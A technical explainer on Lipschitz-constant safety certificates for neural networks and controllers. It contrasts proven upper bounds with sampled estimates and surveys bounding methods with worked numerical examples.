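# Proven and estimated Lipschitz constants in machine-learning safety certificates

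## What a Lipschitz certificate claims and what it assumes

A Lipschitz certificate is an argument that a machine-learning system stays safe under every change up to a stated size. The change may be to the system's input, such as noise on a camera image, or to its parameters, the numbers learned in training. Engineers can test only finitely many changes, and neural networks have failed on changes too small for a person to notice. A certificate also covers the untested changes, using how far the checked system is from failing and how fast its behaviour can change, which is called the Lipschitz constant. If a system is 2 units from failing and its behaviour moves by at most 5 units per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.4 can make it fail.

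Most of the difficulty lies in establishing the Lipschitz constant. An engineer can usually measure the distance from failure at the point under study, but the Lipschitz constant limits the rate of change across infinitely many points, so someone has to prove it or infer it from samples. The formula for the safe size of change is the same either way.

### The m/L argument

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the smallest number such that a change of size s in the input or the parameters changes the output by at most L times s. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) instead calls any number that satisfies this inequality a Lipschitz constant, and calls the smallest one "minimal". Under the first definition, every number larger than L is an upper bound on L, and a certificate needs only an upper bound. For a differentiable function on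 a convex region, L is the steepest slope anywhere in the region (the supremum of the gradient's length), as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity over a smaller region, such as a ball around one point, and cannot exceed the constant for the whole domain.

The margin m measures how far the checked system is from violating the safety condition, in the units of the output that L bounds. Write g for a score that is positive when the system is safe, x₀ for the checked point, and δ for the change, so that m = g(x₀). Then:

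g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖ = m − L‖δ‖, by the definition of L;

and if ‖δ‖ < m/L, the right-hand side is above zero, so the changed system is safe.

The safe radius r is the size of change that the issuer declares safe, and it can be at most m/L. A certificate consists of the claim that the safety condition holds at every point of a stated set, here the ball of radius r, and the argument for that claim. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes, and it is sound if every change it accepts is safe. A false accept is an unsafe change that the verifier accepts, so a sound verifier has none.

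Without some limit on the rate of change, a check at x₀ gives no information about neighbouring points, however close. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), which covers controllers that learn while they operate, states that this kind of safe learning is impossible without further assumptions, and the first assumption it lists is continuity.

### Inputs, parameters and grids

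The oldest of the three common uses puts the ball around an input. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. The margin m over a rival class is the difference between the two scores, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for individual inputs, which they presented as the first. They fix a ball of radius R around the input and take L to be the steepest slope of the score difference inside it. This local constant doesn't limit the slope outside the ball, so the safe radius is the smaller of R and m/L, minimised over all rivals. One may pick whichever R gives the largest safe radius. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds from the global constants. For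 a linear classifier the guarantee is exact.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same theorem with two lines of slope +L and −L through the point (x₀, g(x₀)). The graph of g must stay inside the double cone between them, so the nearest point to x₀ where it could touch zero is at distance m/L.

The safe radius depends on what L bounds. If L bounds the movement of the classifier's whole score vector, measured in Euclidean length, the margin must be divided by √2 times L rather than by L, as Luo and colleagues show. This is because one score can fall while another rises, so the difference between them can change faster than the vector does. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 5, the safe radius drops from 0.40 to 0.28. An issuer who leaves out the √2 overstates the radius by about 41%, even if L is proven.

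The second use puts the ball around a parameter vector. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that proposes changes to its own parameters and a gate that must accept or reject each one. The gate starts from a controller whose trajectories have already been checked on a finite list of start and target positions. The margin m is the smallest distance to any obstacle over all those trajectories, and L bounds how far a trajectory can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts a new parameter vector if its distance from the checked one is less than m/L. This requires one distance calculation and no simulation, which is much of its appeal. The guarantee covers only the listed scenarios, so a new obstacle layout requires a new margin and possibly a new L. For classifiers, *Theory of Minimal Weight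 Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the margin to derive a matching lower bound on how much the weights must change, with the input fixed, before the predicted class can change.

A region of parameters can be certified without a Lipschitz constant. Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest connected region in which every parameter vector provably meets a specification, then project each update back into that region. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. It uses interval bounds, which are computed by passing a range of parameter values through the network to get a range of outputs. These bounds grow looser with each layer, which shrinks the certified region, just as an overly large L does.

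In the third use, L extends a check at grid points to the states between them. Control engineers often prove safety or stability by finding a function with certain properties. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) survey the main types in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. The best known is the Lyapunov function, a generalised energy that must never increase as the system runs. This condition must hold at infinitely many states, so *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints* (2022) checks a stricter one at finitely many grid points. At each point, the energy must fall at a rate of at least L times the grid step, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the energy's rate of change.

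*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems with random disturbances. Its certificate is a function V whose expected value must fall at each step. The mesh size τ is the greatest distance from a grid point to any state in its cell. Moving from the grid point to another state in the cell changes the controller's action, then the next state, then V at the next state. Each stage has its own Lipschitz constant, and the combined constant K is the product of the constant of V, the constant of the dynamics, and one plus the constant of the controller. The verifier checks that the expected next value of V at the grid point is below the smallest value of V in the cell by more than τK. The expected next value elsewhere in the cell can be higher by at most τK, so V still falls in expectation there.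 This is the m/L argument with the surplus fall at the grid point as the margin and the mesh size as the radius.

### A toy case

Suppose a system has two coordinates, x and y, and its score is g = 2 − 5x, which does not depend on y. The checked point is the origin, where the margin is 2, and the true Lipschitz constant is 5. The system fails exactly when x reaches 0.40.

Suppose one engineer proves that the Lipschitz constant L is at most 8. Another estimates L by sampling slopes, but happens to sample only in directions at least 53 degrees from the x-axis. The second engineer finds no slope steeper than 3 and takes 3 as the constant.

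| Value used for L | Declared radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8, a proven upper bound | 0.25 | Every change inside is safe; the verifier also rejects safe changes between 0.25 and 0.40 |
| 5, the true constant | 0.40 | Every change inside is safe, and no larger radius would be |
| 3, an estimate | 0.67 | Some changes beyond 0.40 are unsafe, and the verifier accepts them |

At x = 0.6, well inside the third radius, the score is −1. The second engineer's arithmetic and all the sampled slopes are correct.

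Overestimating L makes the certificate less useful, because the verifier rejects changes that were safe. Underestimating L voids the certificate, because the proof no longer applies to the declared radius. An underestimate can also look like a better result, since a smaller L gives a larger radius and the verifier accepts more changes.

A proven bound that is too high still has a serious drawback, particularly for parameters, because it makes the verifier reject safe changes. In high dimensions, random changes of a given kind nearly all have about the same length, so a modest reduction in the radius r can take the verifier from accepting nearly all of them to accepting almost none. Scrivens gives the formula for independent Gaussian changes: with d parameters and standard deviation σ, the verifier accepts with the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is below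 r²/σ². With 100 parameters and σ = 1/30, a typical change has length 0.33, and a radius of 0.40 admits more than 99% of changes. A Lipschitz bound that is 60% too high reduces the radius to 0.25, which leaves the verifier sound but nearly useless, because it admits fewer than one change in a thousand.

A larger K also requires a finer grid, and therefore more points to check. Some of this extra work can be unavoidable. In the original version of the certificate that Badings and colleagues improve on, V is at most 1 on the starting states, and to certify safety with probability 99.9999% it must be at least a million on the unsafe ones. Its true constant is then at least 999,999 divided by the distance between the two sets. Badings and colleagues take logarithms of the conditions, which cuts the numerator to about 13.8. This is legitimate because it changes the certificate so that the true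 constant can be smaller, whereas the second engineer in the toy case merely used a smaller number.

### What the theorem says in each case

Both engineers rely on the same theorem:

If L ≤ m/r, then every change smaller than r is safe.

The first engineer has a proof that L ≤ 8. With r = 0.25, the ratio m/r is 8, so the premise holds and every change smaller than 0.25 is safe. This guarantee is unconditional in the sense that it doesn't rest on an unproven premise about a constant. It still applies only to the stated model and domain, and it depends on the arithmetic of the computer that evaluated the bound.

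The second engineer can assert only that if L ≤ 3, then every change smaller than 0.67 is safe. This statement is true even in the toy case where L is 5, because a conditional with a false premise is never false, but it doesn't support the radius. A guarantee of this form is conditional. Scrivens likewise calls zero false accepts "conditional" when they depend on an estimated constant and "unconditional" when an analytical bound supports them.

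If L exceeds m/r, the declared ball may still be safe, because the steepest slope may lie off to one side or point towards greater safety. So an estimate that turns out too low means that the certificate never gave a reason to think the system safe, but it does not prove that the system is dangerous.

The argument that the declared radius is safe assumes that the true constant is at most m/r, which we can call the required bound. Anyone can compute this bound from the margin and the radius without knowing how the issuer arrived at L. For the second engineer it is 3, so the question is what reason there is to believe that no slope in the ball exceeds 3. With a local constant, only slopes inside the ball of radius r count. On a grid, the required bound is the smallest ratio of the margin at a point to the mesh size there.

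Multiplying an estimated Lipschitz constant by a safety factor makes the certificate's premise weaker and so easier to satisfy, but does not prove it. Suppose the second engineer multiplies the estimate by 1.5 before dividing. The radius becomes 0.44 and the required bound 4.5, which is still below the true L of 5, so the certificate is void. A factor of 2 gives a radius of 0.33 and a required bound of 6, and the premise happens to be true. The engineer does not know L and cannot tell these two cases apart from the samples alone.

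When L is a product of several constants, as in the grid argument, the premise is proven only if every factor is proven. If the bound for the network is rigorous but the constant for the physical dynamics is a guess, their product is also a guess.

Claims about a safe radius can therefore rest on four kinds of support:

- A proven guarantee rests on a mathematical derivation, from known weights or equations, that L is at most the required bound.
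- A guarantee conditional on an estimate rests on the same theorem with that premise left open, as with the sampled constants of Weng and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues class as yielding no formal certificate.
- A guarantee that holds with a stated probability has a chance of failure written into its conclusion, and the proof of that probability needs premises of its own.
- A merely tested claim reports that a finite number of trials turned up no failure, such as the 200 safe results from 200 random parameter changes in *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026).

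A safety claim can be both probabilistic and conditional. *GoSafe* (2021) proves that its method for robots learning on real hardware is safe with high probability, assuming Lipschitz continuity. If the Lipschitz constant in such a proof is an estimate, the stated probability is conditional on the estimate being high enough, so it does not include the chance that the estimate is too low.

Tests can refute a claimed radius, which the theorem cannot do. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a successful attack on a classifier gives an upper bound on the change needed to alter its decision. In the toy case, a single trial at x = 0.5 would show that the radius of 0.67 is too large, though a thousand safe trials along the y-axis would miss the error.

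## Proving an upper bound on the constant

A neural network's slope varies from input to input, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope that occurs. Finding that slope exactly is usually too slow, so most proofs add slopes that never occur to form a larger set whose maximum is easier to compute. Adding slopes cannot lower the maximum, so the result is never below the true constant. The methods differ in how far the added slopes raise the bound above the true constant and in how long the computation takes.

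A layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant called a bias to each entry of the result, and applies an activation function to each sum. The most common activation function is relu(z) = max(0, z), which has slope 1 when z is positive and slope 0 when z is negative.

### Multiplying the layer norms

The method that takes the least computation uses only the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so it is the exact Lipschitz constant of multiplying by that matrix. Adding a bias doesn't change distances, and relu has constant 1. If one layer stretches changes by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. Luo and colleagues prove that, in general, the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts.

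They also correct the Lipschitz constants of two functions, which earlier papers had put at 1. The constant is ½ for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and ¼ for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function. The old values gave valid upper bounds, but in a network with three sigmoid layers they made the product of the layers' constants 64 times larger than necessary.

A network with two units shows how the product can be loose:

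f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂)

The first layer has norm 2 and the second 1.41, so the product bound is 2.83. But f is the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.41. With a margin of 2, the product bound gives a safe radius of 0.71, while the true constant gives 1.41.

The bound is loose because the two units are never active at the same time. A step of length 1 along the diagonal changes their inputs by +1.41 and −1.41, a change of length 2. The second layer magnifies a change by its norm of 1.41 only when both outputs rise together. Here only one output changes at a time, by at most 1.41, and the second layer passes that change on without magnifying it.

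In deeper networks these errors multiply. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published cases where the product was too high by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. It also gives a two-layer example in which y = relu(1000x) feeds into relu(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but the second unit always outputs 0, so the true constant is 0.

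Part of the looseness comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a relu unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the norms. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling of a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Badings and colleagues tighten their products in a related way, using norms that weight units differently. No rescaling can lower the two-unit network's product bound of 2.83.

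### Following a region through the network

A certificate usually concerns a limited region, where many units may be always on or always off. Interval bound propagation uses the weights and biases to compute, layer by layer, the range of each unit's input over a box of network inputs. A unit has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. Otherwise, it can have either slope. Multiplying these slope ranges through the layers gives a range for each component of the gradient, and hence a bound on the gradient's length. The bound holds throughout the box because each range contains every value that can occur there.

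Take a network with one input and four units:

g(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2) − relu(x − 3)

The network's output rises with slope 1, goes flat, rises again with slope 1 and then stays flat, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is 4. For inputs between 0.1 and 0.9, only the first unit is on, and interval propagation gives 1. For inputs between −1 and 4, each unit can be on or off. Interval propagation then includes the case where the first and third units are on and the other two are off, so it gives 2. No input produces that combination, because the second unit switches on before the third.

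This is why the method works well on small regions and poorly on large ones. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains. Kuang and colleagues agree and add that for small enough regions, the local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

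One remedy is to split a large region into boxes and bound the slope on each separately, though this leaves more boxes to check. A bound on the second derivatives helps bound the slope within each box. If the slope changes by at most H per unit of distance, then within distance r of the box's centre it is at most the slope at the centre plus Hr. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses such second-derivative bounds to tighten its checks on each box.

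Sometimes the ranges make a Lipschitz constant unnecessary. In their grid check, Badings and colleagues need the smallest value of the certificate function in each cell. They bound it directly with interval propagation, because this is generally tighter than taking the function's value at the grid point and subtracting a Lipschitz constant times the distance.

### Semidefinite programming

The product bound lets a unit's output move against its input, which a relu unit cannot do. If the unit's input changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) built a method on this fact, known as LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer, it looks for a number ρ and a non-negative multiplier tᵢ for each unit such that

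‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ tᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every change Δx in the input and every set of output changes vᵢ, including impossible ones. For changes that can really happen, no term in the sum is negative. Dropping the sum leaves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the constant.

Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalue. Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality prove a bound, even if they don't give the smallest ρ. But the form of the multipliers matters. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one per unit because a variant with a full matrix of multipliers has known counterexamples.

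For the two-unit network, setting both multipliers to 1 makes the left-hand side 2s(v₁ − v₂) − (v₁ − v₂)², where s is the change in x₁ + x₂. This is at most s², which is at most 2‖Δx‖². So ρ = 2 satisfies the inequality, and the bound is 1.41, which is the true constant.

This improvement takes more computing time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe scalability problems for LipSDP on the deep, wide networks used in practice. A successor, ECLipsE, splits the single large matrix condition into smaller ones, each the size of a layer. On the MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues tested, ECLipsE reached a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time. When the network was trained with an adaptive optimiser (a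 training method that adjusts its own step sizes), there was almost no gap between rescaled products and semidefinite bounds.

Kuang and colleagues also prove a limit on semidefinite methods. The matrix condition contains the weights but not the biases, which determine where each unit switches on, so the bound must hold even for the worst choice of biases. The four-unit network has a true constant of 1. Swapping the biases of its second and third units produces a slope of 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, which raises the constant to 2. Setting all the biases to zero makes the function zero everywhere, so the constant is 0. LipSDP gives 2 in all three cases.

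Their theorem generalises this. In some relu and tanh networks with d hidden units (tanh is an S-shaped function), changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a multiple of d. With sine as the activation function, the true constant can be 0 while the product bound grows with d, and a method that leaves out the biases can be infinitely loose. The looseness can grow exponentially with the number of layers. So semidefinite methods help when the weights are badly scaled or when units work against each other at the same input, but not when the true constant is small because the units switch at different inputs.

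Restricting the region recovers some of that information, because the biases affect which units can switch inside it. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2026) give each unit its own slope range, and their bounds approach the exact slope as the region shrinks. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies these methods to electricity grids. It also narrows the slope ranges, and it multiplies the first weight matrix by another matrix so that the bound covers only the input directions that matter to the certificate.

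A semidefinite bound can sometimes be proven exact. Every semidefinite program has a companion problem, called its dual. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) shows that if the matrix solving the dual has rank one, the bound equals the local constant. An issuer who gets this result knows that no other method of bounding the constant would enlarge the radius for that region.

### Polynomial optimisation

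The gradient of a network is a polynomial in the slopes of its units, since each path from input to output contributes a product of weights and slopes. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, let each slope take any value between 0 and 1, then bound the polynomial's largest value. To prove that a number λ is an upper bound, they write λ minus the polynomial as a sum of products of nonnegative terms. In the two-unit network, the slope in the x₁ direction is s₁ − s₂. This slope never exceeds 1, because 1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂ and neither term on the right can be negative.

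For products up to a chosen degree, finding the best λ is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably even at large sizes. Every degree gives a valid upper bound, and a higher degree never gives a worse one. But the programs grow quickly with degree. For MNIST images and one hidden layer of 100 units, the number of unknowns rises from about 1.5 million at degree 2 to 930 million at degree 3. Latorre and colleagues reduce this number by exploiting missing connections between units. As the degree increases, their bound converges to the maximum over freely chosen slopes, which may be above the true constant.

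In *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020) tie each slope v to its unit's input z. The equation v(v − 1) = 0 makes the slope 0 or 1, and the inequality (v − ½)z ≥ 0 makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The biases now affect the bound because they are part of z. Chen and colleagues then relax the problem to a semidefinite program by dropping some constraints, which cannot lower the maximum.

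The comparison of the methods used random networks with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 units. A larger band size means more non-zero weights.

| Band size | Latorre and colleagues, degree 3 | Latorre and colleagues, degree 4 | Chen and colleagues | Steepest sampled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.86 | out of memory | 2.05 | 1.56 |
| 60 | 3.85 | out of memory | 2.41 | 1.65 |
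| 80 | 4.68 | out of memory | 2.68 | 1.86 |

The last column gives the steepest slope found at 50,000 random points, which is a lower bound on the true constant. At band size 80, the true constant therefore lies between 1.86 and 2.68, so the best proven bound is at most 44% too high. Raising the degree from 3 to 4 at band size 20 lowered the bound by 8% but took about 50 times as long. Each result is for a single small, random network.

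All the constants in the table are for input changes measured by their largest single coordinate, whereas LipSDP uses Euclidean length. A certificate needs a constant in the same norm as its radius, so an issuer can't take the lowest constant from methods that use different norms.

### Exact search and the hardness results

A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same units fire, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among those linear pieces. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ firing patterns. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) searches them with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both continuous and on/off variables. Its method, LipMIP, takes the network's weights and biases and a bounded region with flat sides. It gives each unit an on/off variable, adds inequalities that tie the variable to the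 sign of the unit's input, and finds the steepest slope over all patterns that satisfy them.

The result is exact if the search finishes. An issuer who stops it early still has a valid upper bound, because the solver keeps an upper bound on the constant across all the patterns it has not yet ruled out. The worst-case running time is exponential, and Jordan and Dimakis think the method is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. They recommend it partly as a reference for measuring how loose faster methods are.

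Computing the constant exactly also requires care at the points where units switch on or off. The function 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Standard software takes the slope of relu at zero to be 0, and so computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule is exact for all network weights outside a set of measure zero. For the exceptions, Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting value is still an upper bound on a convex region.

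Exact methods are slow partly because the problem itself is hard. Earlier work had shown that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Jordan and Dimakis extend this result to approximating the constant under two other norms, which measure an input change by its largest coordinate or by the sum of its coordinates, in absolute value. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a certain factor of the true constant, and this factor grows almost in proportion to the input dimension.

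These results rule out a fast method that guarantees a nearly tight bound on every network. Fast upper bounds still exist, since the product of norms is always available. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) proves that LipSDP for one hidden layer also always has a solution, by giving multipliers that work for any weights. A fast method may still be nearly tight on a particular network, and the issuer can sometimes confirm this by comparing the bound with the steepest slope found by search.

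### Self-attention

Even the product method can fail for transformers, the networks behind large language models. A transformer represents text as a list of vectors called tokens. Its self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and compute the weights by applying softmax to the inner products between tokens. Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit as the tokens get larger.

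Three tokens with one number each are enough to show this. Let two of them be a and −a, and let the third be x. The new value of the third token is

(x·exp(x²) + a·exp(ax) − a·exp(−ax)) / (exp(x²) + exp(ax) + exp(−ax)).

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Consider three scalar tokens, x, a and −a, with the query, key and value weights all set to 1. At x = 0, the slope of the first token's output with respect to x is (1 + 2a²)/3. This is 67 when a = 10 and about 6,700 when a = 100, and it keeps growing with a, so no single number bounds the slope for all inputs. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. The growth comes from its inputs, which are products of tokens, because a product changes faster when its factors are large.

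If the tokens stay within a known bound, the constant is finite, though it grows at least as fast as the square of that bound. A certificate for a transformer must therefore include a proven limit on token size at every attention layer, or use a different kind of attention. Fixing the input, as Scrivens does for balls of parameters, doesn't remove this requirement, because the tokens that reach later layers depend on the changing weights.

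### Networks built to a fixed bound

Instead of training a network and then looking for a bound, an engineer can choose the bound first. One approach builds every layer so that its constant is at most 1 and multiplies the output by the desired bound. A convex potential layer, for example, turns its input h into

h − (2/‖W‖²) · W relu(Wᵀh + b).

Because relu has slopes between 0 and 1, the subtracted term's slope matrix has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting this matrix from the identity leaves eigenvalues between −1 and 1, whatever values training gives to W and b.

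Another approach uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length and so have norm 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce them. The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix by a formula. Björck orthogonalisation only approaches an orthogonal matrix over repeated steps, so an issuer who uses it has to bound the norm of the final matrix rather than assume it is 1.

Kuang and colleagues use the product bound itself as the constraint. They replace relu with cosine and sine, which together preserve the length of small changes because sin² + cos² = 1. During training they penalise the product of the norms, which pushes the network towards weights for which the product is close to the true constant. On MNIST, they tested ten target bounds from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at seven of these, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three strictest.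 Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound, so the constraint had little effect on accuracy on this easy task.

The constraint reduced performance more in the second experiment, where networks with a constant of at most 1 compressed and reconstructed images. The cosine-sine networks had 12 to 24% less training error than principal component analysis, a classical linear method. The other constrained networks did about as well as it or worse.

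Similar designs exist for sequence models. *LipSSM* (2026) builds one with a prescribed bound, then tests the bound by searching over inputs and weights for the steepest slope. With the bound set to 1, every slope found was below 1, for models with 1 to 8 layers and several layer sizes. A theorem guarantees the bound, but the search could have exposed a mistake in the theorem or the code.

A low bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself guarantee a large safe radius. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 10 divides both the constant and the margin by 10, so the safe radius doesn't change.

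### Dynamical systems

A controller acts repeatedly, so a small change in its parameters alters the state, which alters later actions. To bound the total effect, let the state x follow the equation x′ = F(x, θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Suppose F changes by at most A per unit of change in x, and by at most B per unit of change in θ. Start two trajectories from the same state with parameters a distance δ apart, and let D(t) be the distance between them at time t. Then

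D(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ (A·D(s) + Bδ) ds.

Call the right-hand side u(t). Its derivative is A·D(t) + Bδ, which is at most A·u(t) + Bδ. Hence the derivative of u(t)·exp(−At) is at most Bδ·exp(−At), and integrating from 0 to T gives

D(T) ≤ u(T) ≤ δ · (B/A) · (exp(AT) − 1).

This is a form of Gronwall's inequality. The factor after δ is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the state at time T with respect to the parameters, provided that A and B are proven. This bound grows exponentially with the time horizon. With A = 2 and B = 1, it is 3.2 at T = 1, about 11,000 at T = 5 and about 243 million at T = 10. With a margin of 1, the safe radius at T = 10 is about four billionths.

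Many real systems are far less sensitive than this bound allows. In the system x′ = −2x + θ, where A = 2 and B = 1, the state always returns towards a resting point, and the true constant stays below 0.5 at all times. The bound is exact for the system x′ = 2x + θ, which has the same A and B. Gronwall's inequality uses only the size of the slopes and not their sign, so a bound for the first system must also hold for the second unless it uses more information than A and B.

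Contraction analysis supplies an upper bound by proving that nearby trajectories approach each other. It uses a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance that can vary from state to state. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, trains a candidate metric and then checks it. If the metric's eigenvalues lie between a and b, and a certain matrix inequality holds with rate λ, then a small displacement shrinks to at most √(b/a)·exp(−λt) times its original size by time t. With b/a = 4 and λ = 1, less than a ten-thousandth of the displacement remains after 10 units of time. The result applies only while the trajectory stays in the verified region. For two trajectories a finite distance apart, all the trajectories along a path connecting them must stay there too.

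Preciado checks the matrix inequality on a grid, which again requires a Lipschitz constant, and derives this constant from the equations. If the dynamics and the metric's features are polynomials, every entry of the matrix and every derivative of an entry is also a polynomial with known coefficients. The procedure divides the region into boxes and rewrites each derivative around the centre of each box. It then adds up the largest absolute value that each term can take in the box, and the highest total across the boxes bounds that derivative. The square root of the sum of the squares of these bounds, over all entries and all input directions, is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

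Suppose one of the derivatives is 1 − x², for x between −1 and 1. Its largest absolute value is 1, but adding the largest absolute value of each term gives a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. If the interval is split into two equal boxes, the right-hand box is centred at ½, and substituting x = ½ + w turns the polynomial into ¾ − w − w². The absolute value of w is at most ½, so the bound is ¾ + ½ + ¼ = 1.5, and the left-hand box gives the same. Four boxes lower the bound to 1.125. Smaller boxes tighten the bound, which never falls below the true maximum.

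The grid check needs far more computation in high dimensions. Take a region that runs from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, a Lipschitz bound of 50, and a matrix inequality that holds everywhere with a margin of 0.5. Preciado's formula requires 143 points per axis in two dimensions, or about 20,000 in all. In six dimensions it requires 246 per axis, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ in all. The check can reject a valid metric if the margin is too small for the grid. An acceptance counts as proof only if the arithmetic is also sound, so Preciado computes the coefficients exactly and rounds later results in the direction that makes acceptance harder.

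## Checking that a bound called proven is proven

The issuer of a certificate usually takes the upper bound on L from a program's output. That number can be too low even when the theorem behind it is correct. The program may approximate a step, the theorem may cover one point while the certificate covers a region, or the network may run in different arithmetic than the proof assumes. The theorem can also be wrong, as happened with one of the best-known bounding methods.

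### Norms that software approximates from below

A product of spectral norms is an upper bound only if every computed norm in it is at least the true value. Software often computes the spectral norm of a matrix M by power iteration. It starts with some vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM, and rescales it to length 1 each time, which turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. It then reports ‖Mv‖. The spectral norm is the largest value of ‖Mv‖ over all vectors v of length 1, so the reported value can't exceed it. Power iteration therefore approaches the true norm from below, and its result is an estimate.

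*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing a matrix A by AᵀA squares its spectral norm. After k replacements, the Frobenius norm is therefore at least the original spectral norm raised to the power 2ᵏ, so its 2ᵏ-th root is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest stretch dominate the others.

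For example, power iteration can start in the direction (1, 3) on the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 4, whose spectral norm is 5.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.11 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 4.23 | 5.45 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 5.0001 |

After four steps, power iteration is still almost 4% too low. With a margin of 2, this estimate gives a radius of 0.415, but only 0.40 is safe. If ten layers each had this error, the product of their norms would be about 31% too low. Waiting for the value to settle is also unreliable, because power iteration started from the direction (0, 1) gives exactly 4 at every step.

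*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) lists power iteration among the popular methods and notes that certification needs an upper bound. Power iteration doesn't guarantee one, so the issuer should check which algorithm the code calls and, if it is power iteration, recompute the norms with a method that does. The Frobenius norm alone would be valid but loose. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that simple formulas of this kind put each hidden layer's norm 4 to 16 times too high, which made the products of the norms up to 10¹⁰ times too high.

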